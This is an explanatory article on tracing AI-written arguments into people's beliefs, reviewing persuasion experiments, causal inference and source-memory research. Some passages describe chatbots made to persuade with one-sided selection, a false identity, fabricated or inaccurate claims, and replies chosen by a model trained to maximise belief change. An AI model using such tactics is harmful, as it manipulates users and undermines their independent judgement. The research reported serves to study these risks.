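# Tracing how AI-generated arguments shape later human beliefs and decisions

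## What does it mean to trace an AI argument into someone's beliefs?

An AI argument is a reason for or against a claim, worded by a language model. It remains an AI argument when people repeat it. Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text of their own, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Tracing an AI argument means following it from the model's output to the people who read it, and then to what they believe, write and decide. Researchers take their measures of belief from social psychology, their tests of cause and effect from statistics, and their methods for recognising machine-written text from computer science. Tracing is difficult mainly because people put a chatbot's reasons into their own words, may not mention where the reasons came from, and may later forget.

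### A letter about school tests

Suppose a town council will soon vote on whether to keep an annual standardized test in the schools it runs. A resident without a firm opinion asks a chatbot for the pros and cons of such tests. Its answer includes the argument that teachers under pressure to raise scores stop teaching whatever the test doesn't cover, so scores can rise while pupils learn less. She finds this convincing. Ten days later she makes the argument in a letter to the local paper, in her own words and with an example from her son's school, where test practice has replaced a weekly music lesson. The letter does not mention the chatbot. A councillor who has never discussed schools with an AI reads the letter, repeats its main argument at the council meeting and votes to drop the test.

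Between the model and the vote the argument passes through seven links, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Link | In the example | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | The model produces the argument about untested subjects | The company's logs, or the resident's saved chat |
| Exposure | The resident reads it | Her replies in the chat |
| Adoption | She comes to believe it and reasons from it | Her answers to the same questions before and after |
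| Loss of the source | She forgets the chatbot, or leaves it out | A memory test; a letter without attribution |
| Restatement | She makes the argument in her own words | The letter, set beside the chat |
| Effect on others | Readers change their views, the councillor perhaps among them | A comparison of people who did and did not see the letter |
| Decision | The councillor votes | Minutes, drafts, his stated reasons |

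An argument can fail to influence someone at any step. The resident might skim the answer and retain nothing, or follow the argument and reject it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, treats getting someone's attention and shifting their existing view as separate obstacles, which is a good reason to distinguish exposure from adoption. Exposure can also span many conversations. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) distinguishes acute persuasion, over minutes or days, from gradual persuasion, over weeks or months. A saved chat from one evening would miss most of the gradual kind.

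Adopting an AI's argument takes more than agreeing with it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets three conditions for saying that someone has let an AI form a belief for them. The AI's output must have helped cause the person to take up the belief (uptake), the person must reason from the belief or act on it (formation), and the belief must continue to guide them at other times and in other settings (integration). The resident meets the formation condition by writing the letter. Only her later behavior, such as whether she argues the same way about a different exam next year, would show whether she meets the integration condition. The boundary is loose, because the paper first requires all three conditions and later allows that uptake and formation may be enough, but a researcher still needs separate evidence for each condition.

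### Origin, causal influence and awareness

People discussing AI influence often conflate three questions: whether a model produced these words or this reason (origin), whether the person would believe otherwise without it (causal influence), and whether the person knows (awareness). In the example, any one of these can be answered without answering the others.

Suppose the resident kept her chat, and it contains the argument about untested subjects, dated ten days before the letter. This shows that a model gave her the argument, but not whether it influenced her letter. Her sister, a teacher, might have made the same point over dinner that weekend, and the resident would then have sent the same letter without any chatbot. Now suppose instead that the chat is lost, but the newspaper happened to print the letter in a random half of its copies, and readers of those copies turned against the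 test. We could then conclude that the letter changed minds without knowing where its argument came from. A short interview with the councillor would establish that he is unaware of any AI behind his argument, but not whether there was one or whether the letter decided his vote.

The wording of the letter and the argument in it can have different origins. The resident used their own words, so a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, would probably not survive in the letter. People complained about teaching to the test long before chatbots existed, and the model presumably learned the argument from them. Calling it an AI argument means that an AI put it into words for this reader, whoever thought of it first.

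Remembering the chat is also different from recognizing its influence. The resident may forget the chatbot altogether, which is a failure of source memory, the memory of where an idea came from. Or she may remember the chat and deny that it moved her. Guingrich and colleagues point out that a belief can depend on an AI even when the person feels she reasoned alone, because dependence concerns how the belief formed, not how forming it felt. Her own account is therefore good evidence of what she is aware of, but weak evidence of whether the chatbot influenced her.

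Statisticians encounter the distinction between origin and influence in court cases. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women blamed the drug Lipitor for their diabetes. If we don't know whether a woman with diabetes took the drug, we can use data to estimate the probability that she did, which the paper calls backcasting. Attribution means determining whether she has diabetes *because* she took the drug, and this can remain uncertain even when nobody disputes that she took it and has diabetes. Similarly, finding the chat on the resident's laptop helps establish what happened, but we still have to determine whether the chat influenced the resident.

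### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour

A person's "views" include several things that psychologists separate, and an AI argument might change any of them. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a belief as a subjective probability, such as the resident thinking it 80% likely that the test narrows teaching. An attitude is an evaluation, here how far she favours or opposes the test. An intention is a willingness to do something, such as write to the newspaper, and behaviour is the overt act of writing. Each can change without the next one changing. She may come to believe that the test narrows teaching and still favour it, because she cares more about being able to compare schools.

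Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, give another reason for separating belief from attitude, which is that some beliefs can be checked against the facts. An inspector could count music lessons before and after the test came in, but no count would settle whether the test is a good thing. The same researchers also note that an attitude can be a stored memory or a judgement formed on the spot from whatever is in mind. A rating the resident gives two minutes after a chat may therefore reflect little more than what she has just read.

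Arguments typically work on beliefs about premises, and there is a simple model of how that reaches the conclusion. Albarracín and colleagues give it in this form, where C is a conclusion and A a premise that supports it:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

Let A be "teachers drop what the test leaves out" and C be "the test harms pupils' education". Before the chat, the resident gives A a probability of 0.4. She thinks C is 70% likely if A is true and 20% likely if it is false, so her belief in C is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. After the chatbot convinces her of the premise, P(A) rises to 0.8 and her belief in C rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. But a different argument, that the test makes children anxious, could have produced the same rise through the last term, which covers every reason other than A. A researcher who asks only about the conclusion cannot tell which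 argument caused the rise, so tracing a particular argument requires asking about its premise as well.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Writers disagree about whether that includes manipulation. Simon excludes manipulation because it deceives people, whereas persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The other kind is rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to deliberate. The study sets aside coercion, which forcibly restricts the options, and nudging, which rearranges how they appear. The wider use of "persuasion"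 suits measurement better because a change on a rating scale looks the same whichever kind produced it, which is why the study calls its measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy".

The line between the two kinds is hard to draw, and no definition of manipulation is generally accepted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a similar account, in which manipulation is hidden influence, and raises the objection that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though their targets notice them. Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief, emotion or reason. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello but also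 leaves out nagging. Still others describe it as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging, but few of them offer this as a full definition because it leaves out plain deceit.

The hidden-influence account is easy to confuse with the question of awareness. If the resident forgets the chatbot, that doesn't mean she was manipulated, because she knew what she was reading at the time and could weigh it. She might also remember every word of a chat that did manipulate her. Suppose the company behind the chatbot had instructed it to present only the evidence against tests. Every sentence could be true, but the selection might still be manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of advertising and food labels. The chatbot could also pose as a retired head teacher without changing a word of its argument. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* classes such a false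 identity claim as manipulating the provenance of a message rather than its content.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which manipulation causes even when it fails, from outcome harm, which requires that the person's belief or behaviour change to their detriment. Someone reading a transcript can find manipulative passages in it, but whether those passages changed the person's belief or behaviour is a causal question.

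### What would have happened otherwise

When we say that the chatbot influenced the resident, we are comparing two outcomes, one of which never occurred. In the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) write Y for an outcome and add a superscript for the action that precedes it. Let Y be the resident's support for the test, from 0 to 100. Y¹ is the rating she would give after talking with the chatbot, and Y⁰ is the rating she would give without talking with it. The effect on her is Y¹ − Y⁰, but nobody can observe both ratings because she either had the conversation or did not. Researchers can estimate the average effect in a group, which is the mean of Y¹ minus the mean of Y⁰.

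Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't will not give that average. Parents who are already angry about tests may be the most likely to ask a chatbot about them, and their anger would then look like an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment removes this problem. Hernán and Robins give the example of someone who wants to know whether looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up too. As each pedestrian approaches, the experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to look up or straight ahead. The flip doesn't depend on anything about the pedestrian, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything except what the experimenter did. If every flip had gone the other way, we would expect the same result. Researchers who randomly assign residents to talk with a chatbot or not can therefore treat the difference in average outcome as the treatment effect.

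The comparison has to be specific. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) remark in *The Probability of Causation* that a woman who took two aspirins for a headache might otherwise have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Without the chatbot, the resident might have read nothing, read a newspaper column or asked her sister. An experiment that compares the chatbot with reading nothing measures the combined effect of the argument and the conversation. Comparing it with a static message, a fixed text that makes the same argument, comes closer to measuring what the conversation adds. Akbulut and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, since their control group read information cards that were as one-sided as the chatbot.

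Two assumptions in Hernán and Robins are especially likely to fail for AI arguments. The first is that there is only one version of the treatment. In their example, the result of a heart transplant varies with the surgeon, and a chatbot that words its answer differently for each user creates the same problem. The second is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which they call the absence of interference. The resident's letter violates this assumption if someone in the control group reads it in the newspaper. If both groups read her argument, the measured difference between them shrinks, even though the argument has reached more people.

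Even a flawless experiment cannot establish whether the chatbot changed a particular person's view. Suppose, using the numbers Dawid and colleagues give for aspirin, that 30 of every 100 people who talk with the chatbot end up opposing the test, compared with 12 of every 100 who do not. The resident talked with it and opposes the test. Because the groups are alike, about 12 in 100 of the chatbot group would have opposed the test anyway. If all 12 are among the 30 opponents, the other 18 oppose it because of the chat, and the probability that the resident is one of them is 18 in 30, or 60%. But the chat may have persuaded those 12 to support the test, in which case all 30 opponents hold their view because of the chat and the probability is 100%. The experiment cannot determine where the probability falls between 60% and 100%, and neither could a larger one. The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where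 RR is the ratio of the two rates, here 2.5. With rates of 50 and 40 in 100, it falls to 20%, so a modest average effect leaves the cause of any one person's view almost entirely uncertain. These limits also assume that the resident resembles the people in the experiment, including in what led her to consult a chatbot.

An outcome can also have more than one cause. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a smoker with lung cancer who lives beside a busy road, and note that smoking and polluted air can both have caused the cancer. Likewise, if the resident would not have written her letter without the chatbot, and would not have written it without her son's lost music lesson, then both caused it.

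### How experiments measure a change

In most persuasion experiments, people rate a belief or attitude from 0 to 100 before the persuasion attempt, which gives a baseline, and again afterward. For example, support for the test might fall from 50 to 42 among people who talk with a chatbot, and from 50 to 48 in a control group that spends the same time on something else. The treatment effect would then be 6 points, not 8, because support also fell 2 points in the control group.

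Other researchers use scales from 1 to 5. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If the SD on the 100-point scale is 24, a shift of 6 points is 0.25 SD. A shift of 0.3 on a 5-point scale with an SD of 1.2 is also 0.25 SD. A follow-up measures the same people again days, weeks or months later. If the groups are then at 46 and 48, the difference is 2 points instead of 6, so a third of the effect is left.

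An average change of six points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people changed sides, so *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) records the size of each person's change separately from whether they switched sides. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they thought the AI had influenced them, so the study measures awareness of influence separately from influence itself. To measure behaviour as well as ratings, Akbulut and colleagues followed the final rating with two tasks, one asking participants for a commitment in principle and the other for money.

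With so many possible outcomes, some will change by chance. Many researchers therefore preregister their studies, which means that before collecting any data they file a dated record of the outcomes they will measure and the analysis they will run. If a team had named attitude towards the test as its main outcome and found no change, it could not then present a rise in letters to the paper as the main outcome it had planned to study.

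## How far do AI arguments change minds, and for how long?

A chatbot instructed to persuade shifts people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 10 points out of 100 in about ten minutes. It shifts their preference between two famous presidential candidates much less. More than half of the effect on political issues is gone within a month. These figures come from a handful of large experiments, most of which appeared in late 2025 or 2026. The researchers ran the models themselves, so they knew the arguments came from AI and had to establish only whether those arguments influenced people.

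### Political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with adults in the UK. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British politics from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position. The effect was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with that position at the start.

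The experiments tested which features of the models mattered. Size mattered somewhat, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a usable chatbot, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

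The team also trained models specifically to persuade. In the more successful method, they trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person, then used it to pick the best of at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and 0.6 points for commercial ones. In a preprint of the same paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that the method raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

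Personal information made AI arguments more persuasive, but by much less than many people had feared. Some models received the person's age, gender, party, ideology and own explanation of their view, yet personalization added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This makes an argument's effects a little easier to trace, because if it works about equally well on different people, a researcher can test it on one sample and expect a similar result in another.

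The most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information had an average effect of 15.9 points, and an effect of 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Candidates and ballot measures

People are harder to persuade when they already have an opinion of a politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards the two groups were 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points.

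Each of these gaps combines a shift towards one candidate with a shift towards the other, so a single chatbot moved people about half as far. In Canada and Poland, people moved about 5 points from their own starting position, whichever candidate the chatbot supported. In the American study, the distance between the two groups was 2.9 points, so the average shift was about 1.5. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two December papers, instead describes the American result as a rise of around 2–3 points in support for the favoured candidate. Even 1.5 points is more than the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point. They also note that the chatbots moved opponents of a candidate more than supporters.

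Lin and colleagues found their largest effect on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong view, those who talked with a model arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with a model arguing against it. Most of them had probably heard few arguments about psychedelics, whereas American voters had heard about Trump for years. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 17 to 28 points.

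The AI persuaded people in these election experiments even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants in all of them knew it would try.

### The role of facts

A model's prompt is the set of written instructions it receives before a conversation begins. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts, each using a different approach to persuasion, and assigned them at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told it to use stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

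The team then used a model to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and compared a sample of its counts with those of two professional fact-checkers. The prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. But with the facts prompt, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

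To test whether the false claims were what persuaded people, the team told one model to make information up. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the team accounted for the total number of claims. The errors therefore look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

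Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether facts matter by telling some of their models not to use facts or evidence. With these models, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. In Poland, the chatbot that supported Karol Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found the same thing with conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model argued against it. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The arguments still persuaded people when the researchers told them the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or instructed the model to inform rather than persuade. Only removing evidence and reasoning substantially weakened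 the effect.

David Rand co-authored all three papers, and other researchers worked on more than one of them, so they are not fully independent confirmations. At Yale, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) got a more mixed result in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They reused the facts prompt from the British experiments word for word and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the facts prompt reduced the share of people won over from 17 in 100 to 13 in 100.

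The two findings are less contradictory than they seem. With a plain prompt, models can still use facts, and newer ones may supply plenty without being asked, so evidence could be essential to persuasion even though requesting more of it makes little difference. But the drop for GPT-4.1 has no obvious explanation, and it means the 2.3 points from the British experiments may not apply to other models.

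### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

The size of a chatbot's effect is best judged against what the chatbot would replace, such as a campaign advertisement. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some participants instead watched a real campaign advertisement, a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, while the four chatbots in that experiment raised it by an average of 20.3. The second experiment tested newer models but had no advertisement. Across both experiments, Anthropic's Claude models persuaded most and xAI's Grok least.

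These percentages are not comparable with the points in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues counted everyone who supported the policy at all, so a person who moved one step, from indifference to mild support, counted as a new supporter. They also intended to test an advertisement opposing a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault left its viewers with a blank page. They instead used a result from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the samples, which makes the comparison on that issue weaker. A video of under a minute also presents much less material than a conversation in which the chatbot typically writes more than 600 words.

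Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the human side a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared how well people and current AI models persuaded others by text chat, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the human groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

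| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; chose the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |
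| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the 275 online workers and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average. But text chat with strangers may suit an AI better than a canvasser who is used to talking on doorsteps, and the result does not show that AI would be more persuasive than people face to face. It is also weak evidence about messages between friends.

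To find out where the AI's advantage came from, the team limited the speed and length of its replies. Debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. But the limits changed speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

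*Just the Facts* may be consistent with this, even though asking the model to be brief roughly halved its replies without clearly weakening the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim matters less than the one before. By their figures, cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduces the effect by 4.2 points, so halving them would reduce it by about 2.6 points out of 14, or less than a fifth. Costello and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a loss of half, and could easily have missed a loss of a fifth.

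It is still unclear why more claims persuade better, and the answer matters for tracing. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, and a researcher could then look for that argument in what the person later writes. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, in which case no single argument is responsible. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

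A further experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21p. The donations were real but small, and people may be more careful with a monthly payment from their own bank account.

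### Why a review of earlier studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 SD, or about half a point on a 100-point scale with an SD of 24.

Part of the explanation is that the studies tested older models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Nearly half of the participants came from one earlier paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, which found no significant difference between a Claude model and campaign advertisements. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in almost the same setting, the models were more persuasive than the advertisements. This is better evidence of a change over time than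 a comparison between unrelated studies.

The format also differed, as seven of the twelve comparisons in the review used a single written message. In those seven, the model could not answer objections or produce several long replies while a human was still typing their first. One would expect rough equality in those conditions, since an AI limited to human speed and length only tied with the coached debaters.

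The results behind the average also vary a lot, and about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. With only seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues could not establish which differences were responsible. Their average is a fair summary of results for older models, especially with short texts, but it doesn't describe a long conversation with a current model.

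### How much of the effect does a fixed text keep?

AI arguments mostly circulate as fixed texts. In the school test example, the resident talked with a chatbot, but the councillor only read her letter. Two of the experiments let us estimate how much persuasion is lost when people read a message and cannot reply.

| Experiment | Effect of a message | Effect of a conversation | Share kept by the message |
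| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points | About two thirds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | About two thirds |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Roughly 10 points | Roughly 13 points | About three quarters |

The British paper reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The first percentage doesn't quite match the paper's own figures, in which conversation added 2.94 points to the message's 6.1, an increase of 48%. Either way, a message that takes about a minute to read had about two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, or slightly more.

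The higher share in *Just the Facts* probably overstates what a circulating text can do. The model wrote each message for one person, in answer to the reasons the person had just given for believing the theory, which isn't possible in a letter to a newspaper. Two thirds is the better estimate, but it applies only to people who read the text to the end, as paid participants usually do. Someone who passes on an AI argument in their own words may also drop most of the supporting claims, and no experiment here measured how much that reduces the effect.

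### A month later, and ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If the effect of a fixed text fades at the same rate, a message that first moved people by 6 or 7 points would still have an effect of about 2.5 points after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants to rate the same political issues again, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, with a confidence interval from 3% to about a quarter. The effect on donations did not last. When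 people had another chance to give about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence.

The two follow-ups suggest that most of the fading happens early. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, a fall to 40% after one month would leave 16% after two months and only 1% after five. Instead, 14% remained after five to ten months, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants. Perhaps what is fresh in mind after a conversation fades quickly, while a smaller change in attitude remains.

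A lasting effect also helps to answer an objection to this whole line of research, that participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. That might explain a difference measured five minutes after a chatbot has argued with people, but it is a less plausible explanation of a difference that remains months later.

### How a follow-up can mislead

Some participants skip the follow-up, and those who return may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot moves 50 people by 12 points each and another 50 not at all, for an average of 6. A month later, everyone who moved has lost half of that change, so the true average is 3. But 40 of them return for the follow-up, and only 20 of the others do. The average among these 60 people is 4 points, and a researcher who compares this with the original 6 will conclude that two thirds of the effect remains. Comparing it with the same 60 people's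 original average of 8 points gives the correct answer, one half.

Both follow-ups by Hackenburg's teams compare the same people in this way, which leaves out anyone who did not return. In the 2026 study, that was nearly a third of the participants in the attitude experiments. Random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison if one group loses more people than the other, or different kinds of people. Reassuringly, return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. The AI's advantage also held when the team gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and when it made pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

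The other main problem is regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from day to day, so anyone chosen for an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if nothing has happened. *Just the Facts* included only people who rated their conspiracy belief at 50 or above, and some of them would have drifted down without any argument. Costello and colleagues therefore had a control group in their second experiment chat with the AI about firefighters, medical care, or cats and dogs. Any drift should be the same in that group, so subtracting it leaves the effect of the argument.

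In Lin and colleagues' Canadian study, the chatbot that supported Mark Carney seemed to reduce the likelihood of voting by 1.2 points among his supporters who had said they were 100% likely to vote. The chatbot probably didn't cause this drop, because people who start at 100% can only stay there or go down.

The same problem affects the best-known figure for how long AI persuasion lasts in an election, the "third" that remained after more than a month in the American experiment. Lin and colleagues calculated it by testing how well each person's shift immediately after the conversation predicted their shift at follow-up, with both measured from the same starting point. If the later shift is typically a third of the earlier one, a third has persisted. This method detects small lasting effects better than a simple comparison of the two groups, but it would miss a sleeper effect, which appears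 only after a delay.

Its weakness is that both changes are measured from the same first rating. If someone's first rating is accidentally too low, both later ratings will look like increases, and the error will look like lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for the first rating. With that adjustment, 39% of the change in Harris supporters' likelihood of voting seemed to persist, compared with 55% without it.

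For preference between the candidates, the adjusted estimate was that 34% of the initial 2.9-point effect remained. The estimate fell to 25% when the team assumed that the 16% of participants who did not return had fully reverted to their original view. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gave 26%, but the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates amount to at most about one point, so the American experiment is weak evidence that a single conversation has a lasting effect on a presidential vote. The British follow-ups are stronger evidence of lasting effects on views about political issues, because the initial effects were larger.

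Lin and colleagues also asked the returning participants what they remembered of the conversation. Those who remembered something had kept somewhat more of their change in candidate preference than those who remembered nothing, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It remains possible that an AI argument continues to influence people who have forgotten the conversation.

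## Do people remember which ideas came from an AI?

People often forget which ideas came from an AI. In an experiment published in 2026, people took ideas from a chatbot and wrote their own sentences about them. A week later, they usually said that the ideas had been theirs. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied similar mistakes among people who brainstorm together. The obvious way to trace an argument is to ask people where they got it, but these mistakes make their answers less reliable.

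Remembering where you came across something (source memory) is generally harder than knowing only that you have come across it before (item memory), as Huang and Shanks (2021) note in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. The resident who asked a chatbot about school tests may recognize the argument about untested subjects at once but still be unsure whether she got it from the chatbot, her sister or the newspaper.

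### How people infer a source

The leading explanation of such errors is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in their review *Source Monitoring* (1993). According to the framework, people infer a memory's source from its features, such as sights and sounds, time and place, emotions, and the mental effort involved, because the memory carries no label that identifies its source. For example, *Monitoring what is real* describes someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio. A memory of mental effort suggests that the person thought of something herself.

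Johnson later wrote an encyclopedia entry with Karen Mitchell, also called *Source Monitoring*, which distinguishes quick judgements from slower ones. People usually go by how a memory feels. If a mistake would be serious, they are more likely to check the memory against other things they know. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may realize that Frank was out of town that day. Errors are more common when people were distracted during the original event, when two sources are similar, or when they have little time to decide.

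If a memory's features are too weak to identify its source, people rely on how familiar something seems, how easily it comes to mind, and what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Similarly, a resident who thinks chatbots are bland might credit her sister with the chatbot's sharpest argument.

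Chatbot answers have few features that help people remember where an idea came from. They all appear in the same window and typeface, with no distinct voice or place to remember them by, and users can paste them into a document where they look like the rest of the text. They are also easy to read, and Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Memory Gap* that people may mistake this ease for a sign that they wrote the text themselves.

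### Unconscious plagiarism

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is claiming someone else's idea as one's own in good faith. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give the example of raving about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it.

The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy produced unconscious plagiarism in a laboratory in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and later to think of new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the rate of unconscious plagiarism in these experiments at 3 to 9%. According to the psychologist Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students claimed at least one of someone else's examples as their own. Both figures can be true because each student gave many answers.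 With an 8% chance of error on each of 16 answers, for instance, about three in four students would make at least one mistake.

People make the same mistake with computers. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, Marsh and Bower (1993) had people take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and found substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. Zindulka and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Joshua Landau and Richard Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences the experimenter provided, and later misattributed much of the material.

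These results are compatible with the generation effect, the well-established finding that people recognize things they produced themselves better than things they only read or heard. That effect concerns item memory. Source memory can get worse when people produce material that closely resembles someone else's, because remembering the effort no longer helps them tell their own material from the other person's.

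Working on someone else's idea makes people much more likely to claim it as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students think of new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then thought of improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the students tried to recall their own ideas. Out of every twelve ideas from other people, they claimed an average of 0.3 if they had done nothing with them, 0.5 if they had imagined them, and 1.4 if they had improved them.

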